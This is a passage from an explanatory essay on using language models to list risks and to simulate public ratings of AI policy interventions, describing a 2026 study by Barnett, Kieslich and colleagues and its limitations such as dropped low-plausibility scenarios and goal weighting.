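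Seven senior specialists who reviewed the agents' lists of risks for the three most speculative products still added 19 that they thought were missing. None of the four products was a tool for fraud, so the results may not apply to deception, although one was a chatbot that imitates a dead person. A payments department could reasonably use a model to suggest routes it had missed, then have its clerks and bank cross out those that are only variations on an old one. The number of suggestions isn't meaningful, because a model can always write more.

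Models can also rate scenarios in place of people. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) started with scenarios about three harms to the media and society, including political manipulation. Members of the public had suggested actions against each harm, such as requiring news publishers to be open about their use of AI. For political manipulation, there were 31 actions. A policy can include or leave out each one, so there are 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, possible policies, which is too many for a human panel to rate.

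As in their earlier study of media harms, the researchers had a language model rewrite each scenario as if a particular policy were in place. A model they had aligned with lay people's earlier ratings then scored how severe the harm was, how many people it affected and how plausible the story was. A search program used these scores to look for policies that reduced the harm, cost little and had public support. It repeatedly combined and altered the better policies rather than trying every one.

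If a scenario scored below 3 out of 5 for plausibility, the program dropped that policy from the evaluation without anyone considering how much it might have reduced the harm. This happened in fewer than 0.1% of cases, so it can hardly have affected the results. But lay people had mostly found the original media scenarios plausible. A planner who applied the same rule to stranger scenarios could lose many of them without noticing. It would be better to set low-scoring scenarios aside for a person to read.

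The recommended policies also depended heavily on how the researchers weighted the program's goals. When harm reduction, cost and public support had equal weight, the program selected only a few cheap and popular actions. When harm reduction had the most weight, it selected many more. People have to choose the weights, and the simulation can then show what follows from them. Barnett and colleagues add that they simulate how much harm people would think a policy prevents, which may differ from how much it actually prevents. They intend the method for early planning, before a proper evaluation.

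Simulated raters are probably least useful for supplying knowledge of how a particular department works, which is what the payments panel gained most from its real raters. Barnett and colleagues note that language models are better at reproducing averages than the behaviour of particular groups, especially marginalised ones. A model might predict fairly well how severe most people would consider a $20 million fraud, but it would have no data showing that the second approver in this department approves payments from his phone within seconds.
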